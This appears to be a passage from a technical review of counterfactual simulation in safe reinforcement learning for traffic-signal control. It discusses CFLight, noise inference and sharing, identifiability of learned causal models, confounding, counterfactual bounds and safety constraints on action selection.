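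Li and colleagues train the generator and encoder five times for every discriminator update. They also set the discriminator's targets to 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which gives the generator a more useful signal early in training. With 20,000 stored transitions, 500 passes took 17.92 seconds on A100 GPUs. CFLight updates the causal model every 50 rounds of policy training, so the model can learn from the traffic that the changing policy produces.

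A learned model was not strictly necessary for these tests, since the program could have rewound the traffic simulator and tried another phase. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but say they want a method for real roads, where nobody can rewind the traffic. When a simulator is available, an engineer can still use it to produce correct answers for training and checking the model.

Lu and colleagues found some evidence that this type of model is useful when data are scarce. They recorded between 50 and 250 attempts at balancing a pole, each 20 steps long, and trained policies on a mixture of real and simulated steps. At every data size, their policies earned more reward than those from three simpler models and three established methods, and the lead was clearest when there were few recordings. The other models also had different architectures, so the comparison does not show how much of the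 gain came from inferring the noise.

### Whether CFLight infers its noise

Li and colleagues describe the simulation in two incompatible ways. In their discussion, they invert the model to recover the noise, then reuse that noise for the alternative phase, which would be a counterfactual prediction. Their pseudocode only initialises the noise once for each phase and never uses the encoder. It takes the causal model, the state before the collision and the reward as inputs, but recovering the noise (abduction) would also require the original phase and the next state. Read literally, the pseudocode draws new noise for every phase, so its results are interventional predictions.

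The choice of noise matters because CFLight scores each alternative by subtracting the reward in the recorded collision from the simulated reward. The recorded outcome includes the bad luck that contributed to the crash, and a simulation with fresh noise usually does not. Even the original action can therefore score as an improvement. In the two-car example, keeping speed was followed by a collision, but it avoids one in 69% of fresh draws.

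CFLight's search for causes has the same problem. When another phase avoids a collision, an engineer can blame the original phase only if the noise was the same for both. Otherwise, the different noise may have prevented the collision.

The program can make the comparison fair in two ways. It can infer the noise and reuse it, as the discussion describes, or it can simulate both the original phase and the alternative with the same fresh noise and compare the results. The second approach estimates which phase is better on average in that state, which is reasonable to teach a policy, but it does not identify what would have prevented a particular crash.

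An engineer can tell which kind of prediction a program makes by using it to simulate the original phase. The model should reproduce the collision every time if the noise was inferred correctly, but often won't if the noise is fresh. The paper also gives a GitHub address for its code, where an engineer can check whether the encoder supplies the noise during the replay.

Buesing and colleagues show that, if the model is perfect, inferred noise and noise drawn from its general distribution give the same answer on average over all logged episodes. Bias appears when the model has learned the wrong distribution of noise, which is likely in any complicated environment. Lu and colleagues cite this work for a broader warning that drawing noise from its general distribution gives biased estimates.

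### Giving every candidate the same noise

An agent that has not yet acted must sample new values for the momentary noise, but it should use the same values to simulate every candidate action. If it simulates the permitted phase with careful drivers and the protected phase with careless ones, the difference in outcomes will partly reflect the drivers rather than the signal phase.

Yang and colleagues give the size of the effect. Suppose the program simulates two actions M times each and averages the difference in their returns, meaning their total rewards. The variance of that average is

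with shared noise: (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / M

with separate noise: (σ₁² + σ₂²) / M

The σ's are the standard deviations of the two returns, and ρ is the correlation between them under the same noise. With standard deviations of 4, a correlation of 0.9 and 20 simulations per action, the variance is (16 + 16 − 28.8) / 20 = 0.16 with shared noise and 32 / 20 = 1.6 with separate noise. If one action is truly better by 1 unit, the program would rank the two wrongly about 0.6% of the time with shared noise and 21% with separate noise. It would need 200 simulations per action with separate noise to match the precision of 20 with shared noise.

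Shared noise also cancels errors that are the same for every action. If the model overestimates waiting time by five units under both phases, the predicted difference in waiting time is still correct. This helps when the program ranks candidates by advantage, but not when it screens them for safety, because the screen compares each predicted risk with a fixed limit. If the model underestimates the risk of every phase equally, the program can rank the phases correctly and still accept dangerous ones.

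The program can estimate the chance that a switch makes things worse only if it simulates both phases with the same noise. Suppose each of two phases ends in a collision in 10% of circumstances. If those circumstances are the same for both phases, switching never causes a collision. But if the program simulates each phase with separate noise, switching will appear to turn a safe outcome into a collision 9% of the time.

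Sharing noise can increase the variance when the noise determines which action is better. An oncoming driver who speeds up may make a late turn safe and an early turn dangerous, while one who slows down may have the opposite effect. The two actions' returns are then negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.9, the variance in the example above is 3.04 with shared noise, almost twice the variance with separate noise.

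Kim and colleagues measured this effect in a task with two actions, where one random factor decided which action was better and another raised or lowered both returns together. They estimated how the policy should change from groups of four simulated outcomes. Without the second factor, the estimate's variance was 3.45 times as large with shared noise as with separate noise. The variances were equal when the second factor's standard deviation was 1.58 times the first's. When it was three times the first's, the variance with shared noise was 0.35 times the variance with separate noise. An engineer can check which case applies by running a few dozen simulations with shared noise and computing the correlation.

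### Checking the encoder with a round trip

Reusing the inferred noise makes sense only if it describes the circumstances and not the action. An encoder can easily mix the two, for example by storing "the car kept its speed" as part of the noise. The simulation of the new action would then include part of the old one.

Yang and colleagues propose a round-trip loss to discourage this. It needs no record of what the other action would have done. For the two cars, it works as follows:

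1. Infer the noise from the accident, which gives −2.
2. Predict the gap under braking, which gives 6 m.
3. Treat this prediction as if it had really happened, and infer the noise from it: 6 − 12 + 4 = −2.
4. Run the original action with the newly inferred noise: 12 − 10 − 2 = 0.
5. Penalise any difference between this result and the recorded gap, which was also 0.

Suppose the encoder is accurate when the agent keeps its speed, but its estimate is 1 m too high when the agent brakes. Step 3 then gives −1, and step 4 gives a gap of 1 m. This differs from the recorded gap, so the loss rises. Training therefore pushes the encoder to infer the same circumstances whichever action it is given.

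A wrong model can still pass this test. For example, a model might reverse the noise under braking, so that next gap = current gap − 4 − U. It would predict 12 − 4 + 2 = 10 m in step 2, infer −2 again in step 3 and return to 0 in step 4, so its loss would be zero. If the noise is symmetric around zero, this model also fits the logged data as well as the correct one, since both predict an average gap of 8 m after braking, with the same spread. Lu and colleagues rule out this particular error by making the outcome rise with the noise under every action.

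When a simulator is available, researchers can check the model more directly by copying a state, running two actions with the same random seed and training the model on the pair. Yang and colleagues include a separate loss for such pairs. They also plan to train a version without the round-trip loss to measure its contribution.

### Inferring the layout of a puzzle

Buesing and colleagues used a box-pushing puzzle in an early test of whether inferred noise improves simulations. The player had to push three boxes onto three targets in a 10-by-10 grid within 50 steps. It could not pull boxes, so one bad push could make the puzzle impossible to solve. Each box placed on a target earned 1 point, and solving the puzzle earned another 10.

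The noise was the starting layout, which the program had to piece together from views that hid most of the tiles. The chance of seeing a given tile at least once is about 10% after one step, 41% after five, 88% after 20 and 99.5% after 50. (The true figures are slightly higher, because the tiles next to the player were always visible.)

The researchers trained separate networks to infer the layout from 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps of a recorded episode. They used over 100,000 inferred layouts to estimate the performance of three policies, which ranged from almost perfect to almost random. The error fell as the network received more steps. The usual method, which reweights recorded episodes to resemble a new policy, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies because the recordings came from a player that moved at random.

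In a second experiment, the program inferred one layout from each recorded episode and simulated ten new attempts at it. Policies trained on these attempts outperformed both policies trained on guessed layouts and a standard learning algorithm that used the same amount of real experience. The second comparison was uneven because the standard algorithm did not have the true rules of the game.

The inference networks also saw the true layouts during training, an advantage that an agent on a real road would lack. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference can attribute a bad outcome to the action when the cause was bad luck, which makes the alternatives look too good. In the example of the two cars, a program that inferred a U of 0 would predict that braking leaves 8 m instead of 6.

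### Editing an outcome or imagining a new one

Kim and colleagues compared two learned models more directly. The ordinary model predicts each outcome from scratch, while the counterfactual model modifies the recorded outcome.

The training algorithm takes a recorded attempt, creates three alternatives to it, and compares the return of each of the four with the average return of the other three.

In the first test, the agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to choose the same number. Random noise changed the result before the agent received its reward. When there was almost no noise, simulations with fresh noise and those with shared noise gave equally precise estimates of how the policy should change. When the noise had a standard deviation of 60, the variance of the estimates was 268,276 for exact simulations with fresh noise and 5,989 with shared noise. After ten million interactions,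 the average reward was −56.9 with fresh noise and −25.5 with shared noise, where 0 was the best possible.

The learned models differed even more in accuracy. At the same noise level, the average error in the estimated policy change was 1.79 times the true change for the ordinary model and 0.003 times for the counterfactual one. This task suits editing unusually well because the noise is added to the action, as in the equation for the two cars, so the counterfactual model only has to learn a subtraction, while the ordinary model has to learn the whole spread of the noise.

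The second test was harder and closer to accident avoidance. The researchers used a modified version of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player must jump over, duck under or ignore each obstacle. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture, on 150,000 recorded decisions. The program generated new outcomes from fresh noise. To edit a recorded outcome, it ran the model backwards from the recorded frame to recover its noise, then generated a new frame from that noise with a different action. Both methods used the same trained network, so the test isolates the effect of inferring the noise much better than Lu and colleagues' comparison does.

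Editing produced more faithful images. When the researchers repeated the original action, the average pixel error, on a scale of 0 to 255, was 0.37 with recovered noise and 1.89 with fresh noise. When they changed the action, the errors in the part of the screen where new obstacles appear were 2.34 and 9.57, respectively. New obstacles appear at random from the player's perspective, so the ordinary model has to generate them, while the counterfactual model can recover them from the recorded frame.

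The researchers then trained policies with each method and repeated every training run 15 times.

| Source of the alternatives | Collisions per obstacle | Standard deviation between runs | Decisions before first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game, shared noise | 3.29% | 0.36 | 113.9 |
| Real game, fresh noise | 7.31% | 14.21 | 103.6 |
| Learned model, editing | 3.77% | 1.15 | 109.0 |
| Learned model, imagining | 7.89% | 14.10 | 97.5 |

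Editing with the learned model roughly halved the collision rate compared with imagining. The standard deviations suggest that it did so mainly by preventing a few very bad runs. With imagining, the collision rate averaged 8% with a standard deviation of 14 points. Since the rate can't be negative, a few runs must have been far above the average and most well below it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that simulates no alternatives, had a collision rate of 3.27%, so good results in this game did not depend on counterfactual simulation.

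Simulation was also slow. A hundred policy updates took 75 minutes with editing and 59 minutes with imagining, but about 7 minutes when the program took its alternatives from the real game. Editing is therefore worth the extra time mainly when real trials are dangerous or expensive.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the recovered noise contained traces of the original action, which the round-trip loss is meant to prevent. A small classifier could identify the original action from the noise with 98% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But the traces did not seem to reach the edited images. The classifier identified the original action from those images with 53.4% accuracy, no better than the 54.8% it achieved from the preceding frame and the new action alone. An engineer who finds such traces in the noise therefore has reason to run the same test on the predicted outcomes before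 discarding the encoder.

Missing obstacles were the most worrying errors for a safety screen, because a dangerous action looks safe if the obstacle it would hit has disappeared. Policy training used ten steps to recover the noise. At that setting, 9.9% of the edited frames in simulations lasting eight decisions had lost an obstacle or gained a false one. Using twenty steps cut this to 3.9% but took 1.86 times as long, and using five raised it to 34.4%. These errors barely affected the average pixel error, which stayed below 0.4% of the full scale at all three settings, so an engineer should count missing obstacles separately.

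## Checking whether the simulated outcomes can be trusted

A simulated alternative cannbe checked against a record, because nobody can observe what would have happened at a junction under a phase that the agent did not show. Li and colleagues checked one example by eye, in which a collision had occurred under the permitted phase. They compared the traffic that had followed that phase with the traffic their model predicted under the protected phase, and took the resemblance as evidence of accuracy. But most cars move similarly under either phase, so a model could pass this test even if its predictions did not depend on the phase.

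Rerunning the simulator under the protected phase would have been a better check, but events on a real road can't be rerun. Trust in the simulation then depends on whether the recorded data can determine an outcome that was not recorded.

### The theorem and its proof

CFLight relies on a theorem by Lu and colleagues that the data determine the counterfactual outcome if two main conditions hold. The noise must be independent of the state and the action. For any fixed state and action, the outcome must also be a smooth and strictly monotonic function of the noise, so that a larger noise value always raises the outcome or always lowers it.

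The proof relies on inverting the function to recover the noise, then reusing that noise. In the two-car example, the agent kept its speed and the gap shrank to 0.

1. Invert: each noise value gives a different gap, so only one value can explain a gap of 0.
2. Recover: in the log, gaps after keeping speed average 2 m, with a standard deviation of 4 m. A gap of 0 is at the 31st percentile. Because the gap rises with the noise, the noise is at its own 31st percentile.
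3. Reuse: the noise does not depend on the action, so it would have had the same rank under braking. Gaps after braking average 8 m, also with a standard deviation of 4 m, and their 31st percentile is 6 m.

This matches the equation's earlier answer, but the calculation used only two distributions, which an engineer can estimate from a log. Many combinations of function and noise distribution fit the same data, and Lu and colleagues show that they all give the same counterfactual because the rank does not change. The argument also covers noise that alters how well an action works. For example, if gaps after braking had a standard deviation of 6 m, the answer would be 5 m.

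As the noise increases, the outcome has to move in the same direction under every action. Lu and colleagues don't state this condition explicitly, although their proof assumes it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove the theorem with the condition stated. In their counterexample, the noise U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two models both give the outcome U when a cause T is 1. When T is 0, the first gives U − 1 and the second gives −U, reversing the noise like the wrong braking model that passed the round-trip test. No amount of data can distinguish the two models. But if the outcome is −0.3 when T is 0, the first predicts that it would have been 0.7 with T = 1, and the second predicts 0.3.

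Li and colleagues also drop the word "strictly" from their version, which allows the function to have flat stretches where several noise values produce the same outcome. This happens with collisions, because they either occur or don't. Suppose the noise is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a collision occurs under the permitted phase when the noise is below 10 and under the protected phase when it is below 4. A collision under the permitted phase shows only that the noise was below 10. There is a 60% probability that the protected phase would have avoided that collision, but the data cannot show for certain whether it would have.

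### Noise with several dimensions

The proof relies on ranking outcomes from low to high, which works for a single number such as a gap. CFLight predicts a grid of 3,600 numbers, possibly from only four noise values. Such grids have no natural ranking, since a grid with a fast car in the north and a slow one in the south is neither higher nor lower than one with the speeds swapped. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, write that it is unclear how to extend the monotonicity condition to outcomes with several dimensions.

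Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has more than one value, a model that fits the data perfectly can still give wrong counterfactuals, even with unlimited data, a known causal graph and no hidden confounding. Suppose the noise consists of two independent draws from a standard bell curve. Many such pairs, plotted as points, form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A wrong model can therefore differ from the true one by rotating the noise under only some actions. It produces the same distribution of outcomes for every action, but its counterfactuals differ whenever it rotates the noise for only one of the two actions compared, unless rotation does not affect the outcome, in which case a single noise value would be enough to describe it.

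CFLight's penalty on negative weights rules out some of these rival models but not all. Swapping two noise values also leaves the cloud unchanged, and the penalty doesn't rule it out because the outcome still rises with each value. Suppose a model predicts the positions of two cars, each as an average plus its own noise. Under the permitted phase, the northern car ends up 3 m ahead of its average and the southern car exactly at its average. The ordinary model predicts that the northern car would also have been 3 m ahead of its average under the protected phase. A rival model that swaps the noise values under the protected phase predicts this for the southern car instead, and it fits the log just as well.

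An engineer would reject the rival model, because a driver in a hurry under one phase would also be in a hurry under the other. Giving each car its own noise value builds this assumption into the model. Engineers can't confirm it from the log, so they have to base it on knowledge of traffic.

### Searching for a rival model

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a test for models that no theorem covers. An engineer trains the model as usual, then trains a second one to fit the same data equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first one's counterfactuals. The loss for the second model is

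L = L_fit + (disagreement − target)²

The engineer gradually raises the target for how much the second model should disagree with the first, and checks how well the second model still fits the data. If the fit gets worse immediately, few other answers are consistent with the data. If the second model can disagree widely and still fit the data, the first model's counterfactuals are unreliable.

They tested this on two synthetic problems. In one, a single noise value affected the intensity of an image, and the theorem applied. The fit worsened as soon as the second model's counterfactuals began to differ from the first's. In the other, both the noise and the outcome had two dimensions, and the second model kept a good fit until the normalised error reached about 1. Assuming that the change of action has no effect gives an error of roughly 1, so in the worst case the learned counterfactuals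 were no better than that assumption.

The same test would suit CFLight, with disagreement measured by comparing the models' predictions of whether the protected phase would avoid each recorded collision. Failing to find a rival model is weaker evidence than finding one, because training may have missed a rival that exists. Li and colleagues ran a different test, adding random errors to the causal model's predictions. Collisions rose slightly with the largest errors, and the effect faded during training. Random errors tend to average out, so this test doesn't cover the repeated mistakes that a wrong causal model can make.

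Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested models on a task in which two hidden numbers fix the shape of an ellipse, the action is an angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle. Given one point, the model must predict the rest of the ellipse. In a test without confounding, where the angles were unrelated to the ellipses, a standard model failed, with a mean absolute percentage error of 607.

Their own method produced accurate ellipses when a recorded third variable influenced both the shape and the angle. The third variable helps because a rotation of the noise is undetectable only if it leaves the noise distribution unchanged. If the noise changes with the weather and the log records the weather, an alternative model that fits the data from dry days will usually fail on wet ones. For noise with n dimensions, their theorem for this case requires n + 1 sufficiently different conditions and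 assumes that the outcome also has n dimensions. A grid of 3,600 numbers would need 3,601 such conditions, far more than a weather record could supply.

### What the risk of each action leaves open

Knowing each action's exact risk is not enough to predict what switching would do in a particular case. For the two phases that each end in a collision 10% of the time, the effect of switching depends on how often the same circumstances lead to a collision under both.

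| Dangerous circumstances | New collisions caused by switching | Collisions avoided by switching | Chance that switching would have avoided a recorded collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both phases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent of each other | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| Never the same | 10% | 10% | 100% |

All three rows produce the same log, because the junction shows only one phase at a time. In general, if the old action has risk p and the new one has risk q, the share of cases in which switching causes a new collision lies between max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p).

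Yang and colleagues prove the general point with another example of reversed noise, where the noise U follows a bell curve centered on zero. In one model the outcome is U under both actions, and in the other it is −U under the second action. Both models give the same distribution of outcomes for each action, but switching from the first action to the second has no effect in one model and changes the outcome by −2U in the other. Data on single actions can therefore determine the average effect of a switch, but not its effect in a particular case or the probability that it does harm. Yang and colleagues supply the missing information by assuming that the physical situation is the same under every action and passing it through each action's causal graph.

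The monotonic model behind CFLight fills it in a similar way. If collisions depend on one noise value and become more likely as it moves in the same direction under both phases, the top row of the table is the only possibility. That assumption is doubtful at a junction, because the two phases may be dangerous in almost entirely different circumstances. A permitted phase is dangerous when an oncoming driver is going fast, while a protected phase makes more cars stop and is dangerous when a driver behind is not paying attention.

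The overlap matters when a court asks whether another phase would have prevented a particular crash, or when a city wants to know how many otherwise safe people a new signal plan would hurt. CFLight's search for the cause of each collision also depends on it. The overlap doesn't affect average risk, so a city that wants fewer collisions next year needs only the risk of each phase, as does an agent that trains on expected reward.

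An engineer can limit the problem by choosing low-risk alternatives. If the protected phase ends in a collision only 0.1% of the time, switching to it can cause new collisions in at most 0.1% of cases, whatever the overlap.

### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

Hidden confounding can also make the risk estimated from the log wrong for each action, as with the operator who showed the protected phase mostly in unrecorded rain. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and the operator shows the protected phase 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time in dry weather. The table gives the collision risk of each phase.

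| Phase | Dry | Rain | In a log without weather | If shown in all weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 2% | 10% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Protected | 1% | 5% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

The protected phase halves the risk in any weather, but it looks more dangerous in the log. A causal model trained on this log would learn the wrong risks, no matter how well it fit the data, because the noise is no longer independent of the action.

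Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary missing information. Unrecorded rain does not cause it if the controller chose its phases from the recorded state alone, because the weather can then influence the choice only through what the log contains. CFLight's agent works this way in the simulator, choosing each phase from the recorded grid or at random. The problem can arise when engineers train the model on logs from human operators or from a controller with extra sensors.

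Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested several remedies on simulated video streaming. A streaming program chooses the quality of each piece of video, and the task is to estimate how fast that piece would have downloaded at another quality. The hidden factor is network capacity, which affects both the choice and the speed. The table compares the remedies' errors with those of a standard simulator that assumes quality has no effect on speed, and adds what each remedy would mean at a junction.

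| How the program chose the quality | Equivalent at a junction | Mean squared error, as a share of the standard simulator's |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Show a random phase from time to time and train on those decisions | 4.1% |
| By one of ten algorithms, assigned at random | Assign signal programs to days at random | 10.0% |
| From the recorded playback buffer alone | Record everything the controller uses | 10.4% |
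| By one of two buffer-based algorithms, assigned at random | Do both of the above | 6.4% |

Random choices gave the lowest error, but showing random phases on a real road is risky. Assigning whole signal programs is less risky, but the theorem behind this approach requires at least as many programs as actions. CFLight has ten phases, so it would need at least ten programs that choose phases in clearly different ways. The streaming task was also easier than a junction in one respect, because a single noise value determined the speed and more capacity always increased the speed.

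### Actions missing from the log

A log may also contain no examples of an action in the relevant situation. If a controller always shows the protected phase when a fast car approaches, its log contains no evidence of what would happen under the permitted phase. The neural network will still predict an outcome, but only by extrapolating from slower traffic. Yang and colleagues note that this problem remains even without hidden confounding.

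A few examples help little when the outcome is rare. If a phase appears 30 times in a certain situation without a collision, the true collision risk could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1% takes about 300 collision-free examples.

Random exploration supplies some of this evidence, but few examples of each action in any given situation. An agent that picks one of ten phases at random 1% of the time will randomly select each phase about 20 times in 20,000 transitions, across every kind of traffic. As the policy improves, it also stops choosing the dangerous phases, so recent data contain fewer examples of them. An engineer should therefore count how often each candidate action appears in states similar to the flagged one, and treat its predicted outcome as unknown if there are too few examples.

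### Bounds in place of a single answer

If several causal models fit the data, a counterfactual probability should be reported as a range. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, compute such ranges for systems with a finite number of states. They place a confidence interval around every transition probability, then find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all values inside those intervals and all compatible causal models.

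Checking the causal models one by one would be hopeless. Each noise value has to specify a next state for every pair of state and action, and with ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰ ways to do so. Lally and colleagues instead derive formulas that need only a few transition probabilities. Suppose the recorded action led to a collision with probability p, and the alternative leads to one with probability q. The highest possible chance that the alternative would also have ended in a collision is

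min(1, highest q / lowest p)

The chance that the collision would still have happened under the protected phase is at least the lowest value of q, the protected phase's collision risk. If the risk is exactly 10% under the permitted phase and 4% under the protected phase, this chance is between 4% and 40%, so switching would have avoided the collision with a probability between 60% and 96%. If the data show only that the risks are 8% to 12% and 3% to 5%, the probability of avoiding it is between about 38% and 97%. If we have 90% confidence that all the risk intervals are correct, we have the same confidence in the counterfactual ranges.

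The ranges cover only causal models that satisfy two assumptions. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely under the alternative action, and outcomes that were possible but did not happen cannot become more likely. Under counterfactual stability, an alternative action can turn a collision into a safe passage only if it makes safe passage more likely relative to a collision. Lally and colleagues report that without these assumptions the ranges tend to be very wide or to run from 0% to 100%.

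The assumptions can also overstate the certainty of the answer. When both phases have a 10% risk, the formulas give a zero probability that switching would have avoided the collision. This result is the top row of the earlier table, and the assumptions rule out the other two rows.

The result depends on how the engineer defines the states. Suppose the permitted phase causes only turning collisions and the protected phase only rear-end collisions, each 10% of the time. With a single state called "collision", switching appears useless. With a separate state for each kind, the formulas give a 10% to 100% chance that a rear-end collision would have replaced the turning one. An engineer should therefore give each kind of accident its own state, even if they are equally bad.

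### The fewest changes that still work

Lally and colleagues use these ranges to find the smallest number of action changes that would have brought a recorded episode up to a required expected reward. The program allows k changes and searches for the policy with the best result in the worst case:

V(s, t, k) = max over actions, min over allowed probabilities, of the expected value of [reward + V(s′, t + 1, k′)]

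Here k′ is k − 1 if the action differs from the recorded one at step t, and k otherwise. The program starts with no changes and stops at the smallest k whose worst case meets the requirement. The search by Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also limits the number of changes, but it relies on a single causal model. Lally and colleagues' policy can also delay a change until the next state is known.

The first test of the ranges was in GridWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal without entering a fire. The evaluated policy's true value was 333. With 10,000 simulated paths as data, the average range was 183 to 398, and with a million paths it was 241 to 389. With exact transition probabilities, it was still 249 to 387. More data therefore removes only part of the uncertainty, and the rest comes from not knowing the causal model.

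They then compared their policies with those from a Gumbel-max model, a popular model that uses one particular form of noise. The table shows the average worst-case value over 100 recorded paths, and higher values are better. The middle column shows the best value any policy could achieve with exact transition probabilities.

| Environment | Lally and colleagues, learned from data | Exact transition probabilities | Gumbel-max, learned from data |
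|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −21.9 | −21.1 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.6 | 34.7 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −24.6 | −11.1 | −78.3 |

The values varied widely between paths, with a standard deviation of over 300 in the aircraft task. The comparison also favours Lally and colleagues' method, because it scores policies by their worst case over all the causal models and only their method plans for the worst case. It still shows how much worse the outcome could be if a policy relies on the wrong model. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so an engineer who relied on it might stop at a repair that works only if the model's assumptions are true.

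In one GridWorld episode that ended in the fire, most simulated paths with one change avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. In a model of sepsis treatment, allowing more changes lowered the death rate and raised the recovery rate in the one episode examined. The calculation took about 10 seconds per path in the aircraft task, compared with 293 seconds for the Gumbel-max model.

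The method requires a list of possible transitions, and CFLight's grid has too many arrangements for such a list to be practical. An engineer could reduce the junction to a short list of states that record only whether a fast car is approaching, whether another is waiting to turn and which phase is showing. But the controller used the full grid to choose its phases, so any detail that the short list omits, such as the distance to the fast car, can affect both the choice of phase and the risk of a collision. That detail then becomes a hidden confounder. The bounds do not cover hidden confounding, which Lally and colleagues leave to future work, along with continuous states and partly hidden states.

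## Choosing by advantage under a safety constraint

After predicting an outcome for each candidate action, the program discards the unsafe ones and picks from the rest. CFLight-Loss, as Li and colleagues describe it, chooses the phase with the highest advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), among those whose simulated reward indicates safety.

In an invented example, a junction has four possible phases and V(s) is 10. The all-red phase stops traffic in every direction. The last three columns show the results of applying the rule with different limits on predicted collision risk.

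| Phase | Q | Advantage | Collision risk | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 11.5 | +1.5 | 20% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shortened permitted | 10.8 | +0.8 | 6% | Chosen | Fails | Fails |
| Protected | 9.6 | −0.4 | 1% | Passes | Chosen | Fails |
| All red | 7.0 | −3.0 | 0.2% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

With a limit of 5%, the agent chooses the protected phase even though its advantage is negative, meaning that it is worse than the agent's average behaviour in that state. A program that accepted only positive advantages would reject this phase and have no action left to choose.

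Ranking the four phases by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by Q, because V(s) depends only on the state and is the same for all four. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q, V is 11.5 here and every advantage is zero or negative, but the order is unchanged. An engineer can therefore leave V out when picking an action, but the advantage is useful for comparing different states, for example to find the flagged states where a safer action reduces expected return the most.

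The risks in the table are exact, but a learned model provides only estimates. If the estimated risk of the shortened phase is between 3% and 11%, a cautious program compares 11% with the limit. If the limit is 10%, it would choose the protected phase.

### Counting the same danger twice

CFLight's reward includes both collisions and waiting time, so a dangerous phase already has a lower Q before the program screens it. Suppose two phases pass a 5% limit on collision risk. Counting only waiting time, the phase with a 4% risk has a Q of 12, and the phase with a 1% risk has a Q of 10. If each collision subtracts 100, the Q values fall to 8 and 9, and the agent switches to the slower phase. The agent therefore behaves as if the limit were stricter than the engineer's 5%, by an amount that depends on the collision penalty.

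CFLight-Q puts more emphasis on safety. It scales one efficiency value and two safety values to the same range and adds them with equal weights.

Some double counting is useful. Without a penalty in Q, the agent would treat a risk of 0.1% and one of 4.9% the same. The screen also covers only the simulated steps, while Q includes later collisions. But the engineer should choose the size of this extra penalty deliberately. One way is to train separate Q-values for waiting time and collisions, then rank phases by waiting time plus a chosen collision penalty. CFLight's causal model makes this easy because it predicts the two rewards separately.

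Another weakness of Q is that it is calculated as if the agent returns to its usual policy after the chosen action. If the program will override that policy again a few seconds later, Q counts dangers that the agent will avoid and time savings that it will not get. Q is also less reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried.

### When no candidate passes

At a limit of 0.1%, the list in the example is empty, and CFLight's rule has no step for this case. An engineer can have the program take the candidate with the least risk, take the default action, or hand control to a person.

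The least risky candidate is all red, at 0.2%. Choosing the candidate with the lowest risk works well when the risks differ clearly, but it fails when a collision is certain under every action, because all the candidates tie. The program should therefore compare the expected severity of the outcomes. For their simulated tractor-trailer, Vaskov and colleagues multiply the depth of a violation by 1 + v²/2, where v is the speed. A collision at 2 metres per second counts three times as much as one at almost no speed, and one at 6 metres per second counts 19 times as much.

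The default action's advantage is that engineers can test it beforehand. If the causal model rejects every candidate, the situation may be unlike anything in its training data, which is when its ranking of the candidates is least reliable. A reasonable compromise is to take the default unless the model predicts a clearly less severe outcome for another candidate and enough similar examples support that prediction.

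A person can take over only if there is time. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a standard for self-driving cars under which the driver has ten seconds to take control when the car asks. If the driver does not respond, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. In the paper's example, the car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds, so it cannot rely on the driver to take over in time. Handing over suits slower decisions, such as choosing a hospital treatment every four hours. Even then, the agent still needs a default action to take while it waits for the person.

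If the list is often empty, the limit may be too strict for any action to meet, or the detector may be flagging states too late.

### Absolute constraints

The simplest constraint is a yes/no prediction. The program simulates a candidate and accepts it if no collision occurs:

c(s, a, u) = 0

Here c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and u is the noise value in the simulation. CFLight's rule has this form. But with a single draw of fresh noise, the permitted phase in the example passes 80% of the time despite its 20% risk. If the program simulates each phase once with separate noise and chooses the phase with the highest Q among those that pass, the overall risk is still about 17%.

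A probability limit uses many simulations:

P(c = 1 | s, do(a)) ≤ δ

A lower limit on the probability of a collision requires more simulations. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.1% takes 2,995 simulations without a collision. At the speed that Li and colleagues report for 2,000 samples, running that many for each of ten phases would take about 12 seconds. This count accounts only for sampling error, and running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the model.

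Researchers who train a policy under a constraint often limit an average instead. Vaskov and colleagues use a function g(s) that is positive when a state violates the constraint and negative when there is room to spare. Their starting point is

E[G] ≤ 0, where G = max over t of γᵗ g(sₜ)

G is the worst discounted violation in an episode. Because it is a maximum over time and not a sum of g, a long safe stretch cannot offset a violation in the same episode. But the constraint uses the average of G over episodes, so safe episodes can still offset an unsafe one. Suppose each episode has a single step, and a car stops 1 m short of an obstacle nine times in ten and overshoots by 5 m the tenth time. The average of G is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it has a 10% chance of a crash. Replacing g with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise removes this problem,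 because the average is then a probability.

### Comparing the agent with a default

An absolute constraint may be impossible to meet. If a car is already too close to stop, every action breaks the limit, including full braking. Vaskov and colleagues therefore compare the agent's policy with a default policy that starts from the same situation. The loosest of their comparisons is

E[G_agent] ≤ E[max(0, G_default)]

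This requires the agent to do no worse than the default on average over all starting states. A stricter version applies in every state that the agent visits:

E[G_agent | s] ≤ max(0, E[G_default | s])

The strictest version compares the two in the same circumstances:

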